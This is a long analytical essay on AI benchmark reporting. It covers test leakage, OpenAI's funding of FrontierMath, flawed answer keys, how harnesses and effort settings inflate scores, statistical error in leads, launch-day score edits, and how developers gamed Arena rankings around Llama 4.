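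Developers have a serious argument for keeping tests private, which is that the tasks can't spread across the internet and end up in training data. The best evidence for this comes from the same announcement's results on ExploitBench, in which a model has to turn known software flaws into working attacks. GPT-6 Astra scored 100%, but it might have been trained on information about those flaws, so OpenAI built an internal version from 20 serious flaws in the Chrome browser's JavaScript engine, all from the previous three months. On that version, GPT-6 Astra scored 39.0%. The older GPT-5.6 Sol fell from 78.5% to 5.5%, or to 11.5% when OpenAI relaxed a limit on the number of steps.

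We cannot attribute the whole drop to leakage, because the new flaws may be harder to exploit. OpenAI also warns that the test's rules may make a full attack impossible for some of them, so even a perfect model could score below 100%. Still, OpenAI published a much less flattering number from an internal test when it could have reported only the 100% score.

The argument justifies keeping the tasks secret from the public and from anyone who trains models, but not leaving them with the developer. An internal test protects against accidental leaks, but not against a developer that uses its own questions to prepare its models. An outside body could hold the tasks just as securely, though a well-known attempt at this ran into trouble because a developer was paying for it.

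### FrontierMath

Epoch AI introduced FrontierMath in November 2024, when the usual mathematics benchmarks no longer separated the best models. More than 60 mathematicians contributed original, unpublished problems, and the leading models solved fewer than 2% of them. On 20 December OpenAI announced its o3 model and said that it had solved about 25%. This was one of the most striking figures in the announcement because the problems were supposed to be new to every model.

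OpenAI had paid for the benchmark. Epoch AI later explained in *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* that OpenAI commissioned and owned the 300 problems at its core. OpenAI also had the problems and their solutions, except for a set of 50 that Epoch AI was still preparing, for which OpenAI would receive only the questions. Under their contract, Epoch AI needed permission to reveal OpenAI's involvement. It asked before the benchmark's launch in November but received permission only ahead of the o3 announcement. It then disclosed the funding, but not who owned the problems or who could see them.

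OpenAI's funding of the FrontierMath benchmark came out in January 2025, after complaints. *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, the post that raised the matter, describes mathematicians who thought that their problems would stay private and that only Epoch AI would run the test. It suggests that some of the paper's named authors did not know OpenAI was involved. Epoch AI conceded that many contributors had been unaware, and that the contract had not prevented it from telling them that an AI company was the sponsor. "We should have pushed harder for the ability to be transparent," Tamay Besiroglu of Epoch AI wrote, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI quietly funded independent math benchmark before setting record with o3*.

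Branford and Kraft treat the case as a scandal. They stress that the promise not to train on the problems was only verbal, and argue that such conduct "invalidates the very idea of AI evaluation". OpenAI staff have denied training on the problems or using them to guide o3's development, and nobody has produced evidence that they did. The complaint about disclosure is well founded either way, because readers in December 2024 could not know that the company reporting the record also owned the test.

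Later results allow a partial check. In July 2025 Epoch AI added a harder set, Tier 4, to the original problems, which it calls Tiers 1–3. It gave OpenAI some of the Tier 4 problems and kept the others to itself. If OpenAI's models had memorised solutions, they should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has. Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath* gives the figures for GPT-5.4 Pro, a model from March 2026:

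| | Solved, where OpenAI has the solutions | Solved, where it does not |
|---|---|---|
| Tiers 1–3 | 52% of 237 problems | 42% of 53 problems |
| Tier 4 | 25% of 28 problems | 55% of 20 problems |

The differences in the two rows have opposite signs, and neither is statistically significant. The second row is the cleaner test because OpenAI had not seen the questions in the right-hand column, whereas it had the questions for all of Tiers 1–3. An earlier model, GPT-5 Pro, showed a similar pattern. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reports that it solved eight of the 48 problems over two runs, and that five of the eight were among the 20 that OpenAI did not have. The number expected by chance is three or four.

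These results make it unlikely that GPT-5.4 Pro or GPT-5 Pro owed much to memorised answers. They don't show whether the same is true of o3, an earlier model that OpenAI tested on its own. A developer that owns a few hundred expert problems can also use them to find out which training methods work for problems of that type. A model trained that way would improve on the hidden problems too, so these results would not reveal this subtler advantage. Rivals lack this opportunity because Epoch AI needs OpenAI's written permission to share the commissioned problems. Two of the nine rows in GPT-5.5's opening table were FrontierMath scores.

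Epoch AI promised to tell contributors about funding and data access before they take part, and to disclose both publicly without waiting for complaints. Its benchmark pages now carry a notice about OpenAI's funding and also disclose funding from other developers. *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* records that xAI paid for an evaluation of its model Grok 4 in July 2025 and provided computing credits, and that Epoch AI signed no confidentiality agreement. Grok 4 scored 2% on Tier 4.

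Many FrontierMath problems contained errors. OpenAI noticed more of them than expected while testing its models, according to 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026), a report from a Chinese technology site, so the funder's access had at least one benefit. Epoch AI used two AI models to search for suspicious problems and asked mathematicians to review the results. In May 2026, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* warned that the search had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* gives a higher final count. The version released on 12 June corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

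Scores from before and after the correction are therefore not comparable. GPT-5.5 scored 35.4% on Tier 4 in April 2026 using the old version, in which 19 of 50 problems needed correction or removal, while GPT-5.6 Sol scored 83.0% on the new version. Some of the rise may come from repairs to the test, although the models certainly improved a great deal too.

By September 2026, GPT-6 Astra had scored 97.6% on Tier 4, or 40 of the 41 problems that Epoch AI keeps private. The best score was about 5% when Tier 4 appeared fourteen months earlier, and Epoch AI had written that AI might not solve some of the problems for decades. GPT-6 Astra also solved the last problem that no earlier model had solved. The problem's author, Jay Pantone of Marquette University, said that previous models had looked for numerical shortcuts, while this solution was close to his own. Epoch AI declared the tier saturated.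 Each problem is worth 2.4 points, so the gap between the scores that 量子位 and OpenAI's announcement list for Claude Fable 5, 90.2% and 87.8%, amounts to one problem.

Epoch AI's next test avoids the question of who holds the solutions, because nobody had them when it was built. For *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom selected 68 of the mathematician Paul Erdős's conjectures that were still open in August 2026. A model must prove or disprove each one in Lean, a language in which a computer can check every step, on a budget of $300 per problem. GPT-6 Astra solved two of the 68 problems, or 3%. Developers had been announcing open problems that their models had solved, but Adamczewski and Bloom argue that such demonstrations fall short of a systematic study. The fixed list addresses this selective reporting by counting failures as well as successes.

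### Flawed tests stay in use

Epoch AI took 19 months to correct FrontierMath, and developers who quoted the faulty version in the meantime could say they did not know about the errors. "Humanity's Last Exam" describes the exam as a test at the frontier of human knowledge, intended to be the last academic benchmark of its kind. Developers had a public warning about errors in the exam. In July 2025 the research organisation FutureHouse reviewed its text-only chemistry and biology questions. Baack and colleagues quote FutureHouse's finding that about 29% (±3.7 percentage points) had answers that directly conflict with evidence in peer-reviewed literature.

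Developers kept using the exam, and more than 60% of its mentions in 2025's announcements came after the review. This is limited evidence that they were indifferent to the review, because the exam was published only in January 2025 and new benchmarks take time to catch on. If developers had mentioned it at a steady rate all year, roughly half of the mentions would still have come after the review. The figure does rule out that the review put many of them off. MMLU, an older test of general knowledge, also remained in use after researchers showed that it contained a substantial number of errors, including wrong answers in the key. It was the tenth most popular benchmark of 2025.

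Biology, medicine and chemistry questions make up about 18% of Humanity's Last Exam. If 29% of them have doubtful answers, about 5% of the whole exam is in doubt, and more if the subjects FutureHouse did not examine have similar problems. A model that answers a question correctly loses the mark if the answer key is wrong. Errors on this scale hardly matter when one model scores 20% and another 60%, but they do matter when comparing the leading models. In OpenAI's September 2026 announcement, the three Claude models with a score on the exam are within 1.4 points of each other.

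Developers also find it hard to drop a flawed test because rivals have published scores on it, customers expect to see it, and an empty cell in the results table may look like a bad result. Each company may therefore find it safer to keep reporting a test that all of them know is faulty. OpenAI still reported Humanity's Last Exam in September 2026, more than a year after the review, even though a rival's model scored higher than its own.

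## How test settings and chance move a score

Two developers that report scores on the same benchmark may have run quite different tests. Anthropic reported that the version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet it released in October 2024 scored 65% on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 multiple-choice science questions. Epoch AI ran the model on the same questions 16 times, and it averaged 55%, with a standard error of 3 points. Chance largely averages out over 16 runs, so it is unlikely to explain the ten-point gap. Epoch AI attributed the gap to test settings but could not tell which ones. Evaluators often don't report the prompt they used or the temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are.

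### Prompts, repeated attempts and votes

GPQA Diamond is about as simple to run as any benchmark. Even so, Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* compares four public programs for running it and finds that each words the instructions differently. Epoch AI tried several prompts and temperatures on gpt-oss, an open model from OpenAI, and got averages between 74% and 80%. The benchmark has so few questions that chance could account for the whole spread. *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong* reports larger effects from reruns of four other benchmarks, where prompt design moved accuracy by 5 to 9 points. A change that helped on one type of task could hurt on another.

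Evaluators can raise a score much further by giving the model several attempts at each task and counting the task as solved if any attempt succeeds. If each attempt succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, all *k* attempts fail with probability (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>. The chance of at least one success is therefore

1 − (1 − *p*)<sup>*k*</sup>

If a model has a probability *p* = 0.5 of solving a task on each attempt and gets *k* = 4 independent attempts, the probability that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*k* = 1 − 0.0625 = 0.9375. Counting the task as solved when any attempt succeeds therefore raises the success rate from 50% to 93.75% without any change in the model.

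Actual gains from extra attempts are usually smaller than the formula predicts, because tasks differ in difficulty and more attempts do not help with a task the model cannot do at all. OpenAI published one-attempt and four-attempt scores for SRE-Bench, a test of working out what a program does without its source code. GPT-6 Astra solved 88.0% of the tasks in one attempt and 99.2% within four, while GPT-5.6 Sol went from 55.9% to 68.7%. If every task had been equally hard for Sol, it would have solved 96% within four attempts.

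The same runs can produce very different scores. In *ORAgentBench* (2026), a test of planning and optimisation problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro attempted one group of 32 tasks three times. It passed 39.6% on average, but solved 56.3% at least once and only 21.9% all three times. The highest figure is fair if users can easily tell which attempt worked, as with a program that either runs or crashes. The lowest figure is a better guide if nobody will check the answers.

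In majority voting, the model answers each question several times and the evaluator marks only the most common answer. This raises a score when the model usually gets the questions right. For example, if a question has two possible answers and the model picks the right one 60% of the time, a majority of five tries will be right 68% of the time. If the model is right only 40% of the time, voting lowers its chance to 32%. A developer could use voting without disclosing it, but Epoch AI found no evidence of this when it checked GPQA Diamond scores for models that eight developers released up to 2025. The published scores were at most 2.8 points above the scores Epoch AI measured itself.

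### Reasoning, tools and agent software

Most leading models now write out their reasoning before they answer, and users can choose how much effort the model spends on this. Artificial Analysis (2026) tested Claude Fable 5.1 at five effort settings. The model's score on the Intelligence Index rose from 58 at the lowest setting to 66 at the highest, where it produced 11 times as much text. It led every other model at the highest setting, but at the lowest it would have ranked below GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 61 at its own maximum.

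Access to tools can change a score even more. According to *You're reading LLM leaderboards wrong*, OpenAI's o4-mini scored 74% with tools and 38% without them on MatSciBench, a set of materials science problems.

The harness around a model also has a large effect on its score in some studies. *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness* (2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Pro with a standard harness and 55.4% with Claude Code, Anthropic's own product. On SWE-bench Verified, Epoch AI reports that changing the harness shifts scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and 15 points for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

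The harness had less effect in more recent coding tests. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) tested three models, each with three harnesses. Accuracy hardly changed for two of the models, but the third, Inkling, scored 5.8 to 7.5 points lower with one harness than with the other two. The harness explained 0.3% of the variation in whether a run solved its task, and the choice of model explained 2.7%. Both shares are small because most of the variation came from other sources, especially differences between tasks.

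*Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) compared the simple mini-swe-agent harness with more elaborate ones on 58 sequences of coding requests. None of the 12 comparisons showed an improvement, and chance could explain the difference in seven. The largest effect was a 29.3-point loss when the Chinese model GLM-5.3-Flash ran in OpenAI's Codex software. A harness that one company built for its own models may therefore work poorly with a competitor's.

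How much the harness affects model rankings depends on the benchmark. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measured how well rankings agree across harnesses, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Agreement was 0.85 for CORE-Bench Hard, a test of reproducing research, but only 0.15 for OnlineMind2Web, a test of using websites. The second estimate is very uncertain, with a plausible range from almost 0 to 0.58.

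The computer that an agent works on also affects its score. In Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals*, engineers ran Terminal-Bench 2.0 with the same model, harness and tasks, and changed only the limits on memory and processing power. The score was 6 points higher with the most generous limits than with the strictest. Up to about three times the recommended resources, the extra memory and processing power mostly prevented crashes, and the score hardly changed. Beyond that, the model could install large packages and run heavy computations, so it solved tasks it had previously failed. On SWE-bench, five times as much memory added only 1.54 points.

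The grading method can change which model comes first. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2* gives two results for AA-Briefcase, a test of office work. When graders used a list of criteria, Fable 5.2 scored 66.1% and Claude Opus 5.5 scored 61.2%. But Opus 5.5 led by 1800 to 1785 on the benchmark's Elo rating, which is based on comparing models' work in pairs. Grading against an answer key can also produce odd results. In Epoch AI's runs of GPQA Diamond, some older models scored about 15%, below the 25% expected from random guessing, because they lost the mark whenever they did not write their answer in the required format.

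### When the product is more than one model

Separate AI systems screen each request to Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic launched on 9 June 2026. If they flag a request as related to cybersecurity, biology, chemistry or attempts to copy Fable 5's abilities, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Anthropic said that more than 95% of sessions involved no such fallback.

That day, Artificial Analysis (2026) ranked Fable 5 first on its Intelligence Index with 64.9, about 5 points ahead of GPT-5.5. It tested the service with the fallback on, and Opus 4.8 handled about 8% of tasks. If Opus 4.8 got 60% of those tasks right, its answers contributed almost 5 points, roughly the whole lead. This estimate is rough because the index is not a simple share of tasks solved.

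*Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article in DeepLearning.AI's newsletter, describes how evaluators disagreed about scoring such a service. Vals AI, an independent evaluator, published one set of scores with the fallback and another that counted every refusal as a failure. The second method barely changed Fable 5's overall score, from 75.14% to 74.92%, but its GPQA Diamond score fell from 93.18% to 55.56%, which moved it from second place to 94th. On Agents' Last Exam, a test of long professional tasks, Fable 5 scored 22.8% and GPT-5.5 scored 23.8% on the tasks Fable 5 handled alone. With the fallback tasks included, the scores were 22.0% and 24.0%. ARC Prize, a foundation that runs reasoning tests, declined to test Fable 5 because Anthropic would have kept the foundation's secret questions for 30 days.

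The two scoring rules suit different readers, but neither shows much about what the underlying model can do, because Opus 4.8's answers are not Fable 5's, and a refusal forced by a safeguard does not show that the model lacks the knowledge. The blended score is more useful to a buyer whose work resembles the benchmark's mix of tasks. A biologist, by contrast, would pay for Fable 5 but get most answers from Opus 4.8. Artificial Analysis still ranked the service first a week later, after Anthropic had temporarily withdrawn it, but the updated index named the fallback model beside the score.

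### One model's best setting against another's default

OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of GPT-6 Astra included scores on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar puzzle games that come without instructions. GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%, Claude Opus 5 scored 30.2% and GPT-5.6 Sol scored 7.8%. In a footnote to GPT-6 Astra's score, OpenAI said it had used its own harness, "which changes two settings to better match real-world performance". It did not say there that the other two models had been tested with a different harness.

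ARC Prize, which created the games, tested GPT-6 Astra both ways and published the results in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. In its standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it chooses to write down. Its "provider adapter" also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long conversations. GPT-6 Astra's best score was 62.7% with the standard harness and 99.9% with the adapter. Even with its reasoning effort set to "none", it scored 96.7% with the adapter.

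The like-for-like comparison is therefore 62.7% against 30.2% and 7.8%. GPT-6 Astra still wins easily, but its lead over Opus 5 shrinks from about 70 points to about 33. The technology site TNW acknowledged in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* that its own launch coverage had repeated the comparison between 99.9% and 7.8%.

OpenAI had a serious reason for using its own harness. It had explained the two settings five weeks earlier in *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026). The standard harness discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time. It also dropped the oldest messages once the conversation passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced the dropped messages with summaries, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%,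 and the model produced a sixth as much text. Both settings are standard in OpenAI's products, so customers would get the better performance.

A developer often knows best how to get full performance from its model. The Chinese company MiniMax, for example, reports a 23-point gain on tau-bench, a customer-service test, when evaluators connect to its model through its own interface instead of a common one. An outsider who uses the wrong connection will publish a score that is too low. ARC Prize accepted that results from both kinds of setup are useful, and now reports both.

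But the same argument applies to competitors' models. Strands Agents' *Our production SDK hit 99.95% on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Claude Opus 5, which scores 30.2% in OpenAI's chart, completed every level with Strands' harness. Strands was promoting its own software, so its figure needs independent confirmation. If it is confirmed, OpenAI's chart is very little help in judging which of the two models is better at these games when each has a good harness. A developer's expertise justifies publishing its own model's best score, but it doesn't justify comparing that score with a rival's score under default settings without stating the difference in the same row.

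OpenAI made such comparisons as early as 2024, and Anthropic has made them too. In *Can You Trust An AI Press Release?*, Chan noted in 2024 that OpenAI had charted GPT-4o's score of 88.7% on the knowledge test MMLU, obtained by prompting the model to reason step by step, against rivals' scores obtained without such prompting. Under the same conditions as its rivals, GPT-4o scored 87.2%. In Anthropic's table for Claude Fable 5.2, one coding row compares Fable 5.2 at its "Xhigh" effort setting with Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at medium effort. The row for a cybersecurity test called CyScenarioBench gives 76.3% for Anthropic and 61% for OpenAI, but according to a note below the table, the two companies' scores come from different tasks. Anthropic's figure in that row, though listed in the Fable 5.2 column, is for Mythos 5.2, a version with fewer safeguards that security teams must apply to use.

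### How much of a lead is chance

Two models tested under identical settings can still differ by luck. A benchmark contains only some of the questions that its authors could have written, and another selection would have given a slightly different score. If a model has a chance *p* of answering a randomly chosen question correctly, the variance of one mark is *p*(1 − *p*). The average of *n* independent marks has a variance of *p*(1 − *p*)/*n*, and the square root of that is the standard error:

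SE = √(*p*(1 − *p*)/*n*)

A score of 90% on the 198 questions of GPQA Diamond has a standard error of about 2.1 points. A score of 80% on a test of 500 tasks has a standard error of about 1.8 points. The usual 95% confidence interval extends about two standard errors either way, so a score of 90% on GPQA Diamond is compatible with a true ability from 86% to 94%.

The formula assumes that the questions are independent. When a reading test asks many questions about each passage, a model that misunderstands a passage tends to get several of them wrong. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, found that the correct standard error on one such test was three times what the formula gives.

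A lead has a larger error than either score. When two scores are independent, the variance of their difference is the sum of their variances, so

SE<sub>A−B</sub> = √(SE<sub>A</sub>² + SE<sub>B</sub>²)

For two models that score near 90% on GPQA Diamond, the standard error of the difference between their scores is about 3 points, so statisticians would normally call a lead significant only if it reached about 6 points.

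Evaluators can often measure the difference between two models more precisely by comparing them question by question. Models tend to find the same questions hard, so an unlucky selection of questions lowers both scores, and its effect partly cancels out when one score is subtracted from the other. The variance of the difference is smaller than it would be for independent scores by twice their covariance, a measure of how far they move together.

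Suppose that on a test of 200 questions, Model A gets 180 right and Model B gets 174. The unpaired standard error of A's 3-point lead is 3.2 points, so the lead could easily be luck. Now suppose the models differed on only ten questions, eight that only A got right and two that only B did. The paired standard error is 1.6 points, and the same lead is almost twice that. Readers of a launch announcement cannot calculate the paired standard error, because it requires both models' results on each question and the announcement's table contains only averages.

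A model's score also varies from one run to the next. Bjarnason, Silva and Monperrus (2026), in *On Randomness in Agentic Evals*, collected 60,000 runs on tasks from SWE-bench Verified and found that a model's score could differ by 2.2 to 6.0 points depending on which run they picked. Results can vary even at temperature 0, which should remove most of the randomness. In *WatchPoint* (2026), a study of web-programming agents, 113 of 980 tasks switched between pass and fail in two identical runs at that setting.

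Repeating the test reduces this noise, but halving the error takes four times as many runs. According to *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), the analysis by Bjarnason and colleagues implies that an evaluator needs about 9 runs to detect a 2-point improvement on SWE-bench Verified and about 36 to detect a 1-point improvement. The extra runs are often worthwhile, because *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) found that randomness in the answers usually adds more error to a paired comparison than the selection of questions does.

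The table below applies the unpaired formula to some leads from recent launches. The first three rows use scores from OpenAI's announcement of GPT-6 Astra, and the last uses Anthropic's table for Fable 5.2. Terminal-Bench 4.0, which tests command-line work, has 66 tasks, according to Snorkel AI's *Terminal-Bench 4.0*. For Terminal-Bench Science, the software company Vellum reports a standard error of 3.5 to 4.5 points per model, citing Anthropic's launch of Fable 5.1.

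| Benchmark | Highest score | Next score | Lead (points) | Standard error of lead (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra, 96.0% | Gemini 3.8 Flash, 95.3% | 0.7 | 2.0 |
| Terminal-Bench 4.0 | GPT-6 Astra, 57.9% | Claude Fable 5.1, 55.8% | 2.1 | 8.6 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | GPT-6 Astra, 64.6% | Claude Fable 5.1, 52.6% | 12.0 | 4.9–6.4 |
| Terminal-Bench Science | Claude Fable 5.2, 74.6% | GPT-6 Astra, 68.1% | 6.5 | 4.9–6.4 |

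Only the 12-point lead is about twice its standard error. If the developers averaged several runs, the errors in the first two rows are too large, but averaging alone would not bring the error below the 2.1-point lead on Terminal-Bench 4.0. In Miller's example, where the questions are evenly spread in difficulty, even unlimited runs cut the standard error by only 42%, which would leave an error of 5 points here. Pairing would reduce it further, by an amount that outsiders cannot calculate.

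The last two rows also give different scores for GPT-6 Astra on the same benchmark. Anthropic reported a score 3.5 points higher than OpenAI did, and that difference is more than half the lead Anthropic reported for its own model.

OpenAI's announcement also reports a 0.3-point lead for GPT-6 Astra over Gemini 3.8 Flash on the coding test DeepSWE. According to *DeltaSelect* (2026), DeepSWE runs four trials per task and uses the same harness for all models, so differences in agent software should not affect the comparison. The lead could still be due to chance. With one attempt per task and without pairing the models' results by task, a benchmark would need about 170,000 tasks before a lead that small reached twice its standard error.

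A developer can also benefit from chance by choosing which of its results to report. OpenAI says its scores are "the maximum at any effort". If a model performs equally well at six effort settings and each score has a standard error of 2 points, the highest of the six will be 2.5 points too high on average. Epoch AI also takes the highest score across settings for one of its indexes, but it does so for every developer's models.

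OpenAI changed some of its reported scores on launch day. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI quietly boosts some of Astra's evaluation metrics*, compared archived copies of the announcement. A draft for journalists gave GPT-6 Astra 98.6% on ARC-AGI-3, which matches ARC Prize's result at maximum effort. The published 99.9% matches ARC Prize's result at high effort, one or more settings lower. OpenAI's figure for Claude Fable 5.1 on the hardest FrontierMath problems went from 87.8% to 78% and then to 83%, a difference of up to four problems out of 41.

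An OpenAI spokesperson told Forlini that most evaluations have noise "within a few percentage points" and that the company had made corrections to give its best estimate of performance. Vincent Sunn Chen, who leads benchmark research at Snorkel AI, was not surprised, since developers are often still settling the model version, harness and grading in the last days before a launch. Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford University suspected that OpenAI might have rerun tests until the numbers improved. The archived pages don't show whether it did, and some of the changes favoured Anthropic. They do show that OpenAI raised GPT-6 Astra's score on Terminal-Bench 4.0 from 57.7% to 57.9%, a change far smaller than the noise it described, on a test where a single task is worth 1.5 points.

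## Rankings by user votes: Chatbot Arena and Llama 4

A developer can run Terminal-Bench 4.0 on its own computers as often as it likes and choose which result to publish. It has less control over Arena, a public website where visitors ask the questions and vote on the answers. Researchers from the University of California, Berkeley, and other universities launched the site as Chatbot Arena in May 2023. It was later renamed LMArena, then Arena in 2026. Many companies use its rankings to shortlist models, and according to The Next Web's *Arena, the AI leaderboard everyone uses* (2026), OpenAI, Anthropic and Google routinely cite them in launch announcements.

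### How votes become ratings

A visitor types a prompt, and Arena shows answers from two models side by side, labelled only "Model A" and "Model B". The visitor can continue the conversation before voting for one, calling it a tie or rejecting both as bad. The models' names appear only after the vote, so people can't judge a model by its reputation, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) points out.

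The share of votes that a model wins would be a poor basis for a ranking, because a model that meets weak opponents wins more often. Arena uses the Bradley-Terry model, a formula from 1952 that gives each competitor a rating *R*. The chance that A beats B depends only on the gap between their ratings:

P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10<sup>(*R*<sub>B</sub> − *R*<sub>A</sub>)/400</sup>)

With equal ratings, each model wins half the votes. If A leads by 50 points, the power of ten is 10<sup>−0.125</sup>, or 0.75, and A's chance of winning a vote is 1/1.75, or about 57%. With a 400-point lead, A wins ten votes for every one it loses.

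Arena's software calculates the ratings that make the collected votes most probable. It can rank two models that have never been compared directly, as long as comparisons with other models link them. If A beats B in 64% of votes and B beats C in 64%, each rating gap is 100 points, and the formula predicts that A would beat C 76% of the time.

A rating also has a standard error, which shrinks as votes come in. Measured in the natural logarithm of the odds of winning, the standard error after *n* votes between evenly matched models is 2/√*n*. One unit on that scale equals 400/ln 10, or about 174 rating points, so the standard error of a rating is about 347/√*n* points. That is 11 points after 1,000 votes, the minimum Arena now accepts, and 6 points after 3,000.

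The method assumes that conditions stay the same over time, but the questions Arena's visitors asked changed. Russian prompts, for example, rose from 1% of the total in April 2023 to 15.7% in December 2024. A model that Arena retired early keeps a rating based on the old mix of questions. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) simulated four models on two kinds of task and found that retiring one of them halfway changed the order of the others. They chose models whose strengths differed sharply between the tasks, so the simulation shows that the problem can occur but not how large it is on Arena.

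### Llama 4

When Meta released its Llama 4 models in April 2025, a version of one of them, Maverick, immediately took second place on Arena. Meta had tuned this version, "Llama-4-Maverick-03-26-Experimental", for conversation and had not released it. People who downloaded the public version were puzzled because it seemed worse than models ranked below the experimental one. Meta's announcement did attribute the score to an experimental chat version, but a reader could easily have taken that for the released model.

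The programmer Willison (2025) reproduced Arena's statement on his blog on 8 April. Arena wrote that Meta "should have made it clearer" that it had customised the model to suit human preferences, and that Meta's reading of the rules "did not match what we expect from model providers". Arena published more than 2,000 of the contests to show what voters had preferred. It also tested the version Meta had released, which came 32nd.

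The tuned model had a recognisable style. According to Surge AI, a company that sells human ratings of AI output, when asked what time it was, the model replied with bulleted options, bold text and emojis but never answered the question.

A rumour also spread that Meta had trained Llama 4 on benchmark questions. Ahmad Al-Dahle, who led generative AI at the company, denied this and blamed the uneven quality on early technical problems at the services running the models. His denial did not address the charge that Meta had entered one model on Arena and released another.

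When he left Meta, Yann LeCun, its chief AI scientist at the time of the launch, told the *Financial Times* that "results were fudged a little bit." He said the team had used different models for different benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *You certainly don't tell a researcher like me what to do*.

Both men may be right, because a company can keep test questions out of its training data and still pick whichever version does best on each test. Every score in its table would be accurate, but no single model would have achieved them all, so customers could not buy a model that performs as the table suggests.

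LeCun's account is limited evidence. He was leaving Meta after disagreements with the company, and he said he had had almost nothing to do with its language models since the first Llama. But his account of what happened on Arena matches what the site had already established. It is unclear how many other Llama 4 scores came from special versions.

LeCun also said that Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, "basically lost confidence in everyone who was involved in this" and sidelined the whole generative AI group. Developers can evidently suffer consequences for a misleading score, at least when outsiders can download the model and notice the difference.

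### Choosing the best of many entries

Meta had tried many other versions on Arena before the launch. Arena lets developers enter unreleased models under code names, and removes those names from the data it publishes. Singh and colleagues identified the anonymous models by collecting 5,864 contests between January and March 2025 and asking the models who had made them. They voted only for ties to avoid disturbing the rankings.

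"The Leaderboard Illusion" traced 27 private models to Meta, ten to Google and seven to Amazon on the main leaderboard, and another 16 to Meta on the leaderboard for images. These counts are approximate because they rely on the models' own answers about who made them. Those answers are sometimes wrong, and 14 private models never gave a usable one. The period included the run-up to Llama 4, when Meta would naturally have been testing more than usual.

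A developer could test several versions privately, keep the scores to itself, and release only the version with the highest score. It could then benefit from luck even if all the versions were equally good. Private tests would be harmless if developers had to publish every result.

Suppose a developer enters *N* identical copies of a model. Each measured rating equals the true rating plus a random error, and the errors follow a normal distribution with standard deviation *σ*. The highest error is below *x* standard errors only if all *N* errors are, which has probability Φ(*x*)<sup>*N*</sup>, where Φ(*x*) is the chance that a single error is. The average of the highest error is then *σ* × *e<sub>N</sub>*, with

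*e<sub>N</sub>* = ∫ *x* · *N* φ(*x*) Φ(*x*)<sup>*N*−1</sup> d*x*

Here φ is the bell curve, and the integral runs over all values of *x*. The table gives the results for a standard error of 10 points, which takes about 1,200 votes.

| Identical entries | *e<sub>N</sub>* | Expected excess of the best score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 points |
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 points |
| 10 | 1.54 | 15 points |
| 27 | 2.00 | 20 points |
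| 50 | 2.25 | 22 points |

A model that leads another by 20 points wins only 53% of the votes between them, but that lead can move it up several places where many models have similar ratings. Singh and colleagues tested this by entering two identical copies of Aya Vision 8B, a model from the Canadian developer Cohere. The copies scored 1052 and 1069, with four other models between them. Each score had a 95% margin of error of about 20 points, so a 17-point gap between identical models is not unusual. A developer with several entries can therefore expect to gain from these chance differences.

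In practice, versions of a model differ in quality, which makes the gain larger but also more legitimate. Suppose ten versions have true ratings with a standard deviation of 20 points, and the standard error is again 10. The measured scores then have a standard deviation of √(20² + 10²), or 22.4, so the best one is expected to be 34 points above the average version's true rating. Four fifths of that gain, the ratio of 20² to 20² + 10², is real, because the developer has probably found a version that voters like better, and the remaining 7 points are luck.

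Singh and colleagues count the whole gain as bias. From simulations, they estimate it at about 100 points for ten versions in one place and about 50 points for 20 versions in another. More entries should raise the expected best score, so the two estimates cannot come from the same assumptions. By the calculation above, the first would require ratings with a standard deviation of about 65 points and the second only 27. Their appendix supports the smaller estimate. The only real pair of different versions they tested, two variants of Aya Vision 32B, scored 1059 and 1097, with nine models between them.

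### Who gets the data

Developers also get data from Arena, because they can keep the prompts that visitors send to models running on their own servers. A developer collects more prompts if it enters more private versions or if Arena shows its models more often. Singh and colleagues estimate, from records of 2 million contests and 243 models, that OpenAI received 20.4% of all the data and Google 19.2%, while 83 open models together received 29.7%.

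A single OpenAI or Google model appeared in up to 34% of the contests that the researchers sampled in a day, while the maximum for the start-up Reka was 3.3%. The daily samples contained only 100 to 200 contests, so these maximums are imprecise, but chance cannot explain a tenfold difference.

Past prompts help a developer prepare because visitors submit some of them again. Of the prompts that Cohere's models received in December 2024, 7.3% reappeared word for word in January. To test how much such data could help, the researchers trained three copies of a small Cohere model, using 0%, 30% and 70% Arena data in the final training mix. They then had GPT-4o choose between each copy's answers and those of Meta's Llama 3.1 8B on Arena-Hard, a set of 500 difficult prompts from Arena. The copy trained without Arena data won 23.5% of the comparisons, the 30% copy won 42.7%, and the 70% copy won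 49.9%. On MMLU, a general knowledge test, the two copies trained on Arena data did slightly worse than the one without.

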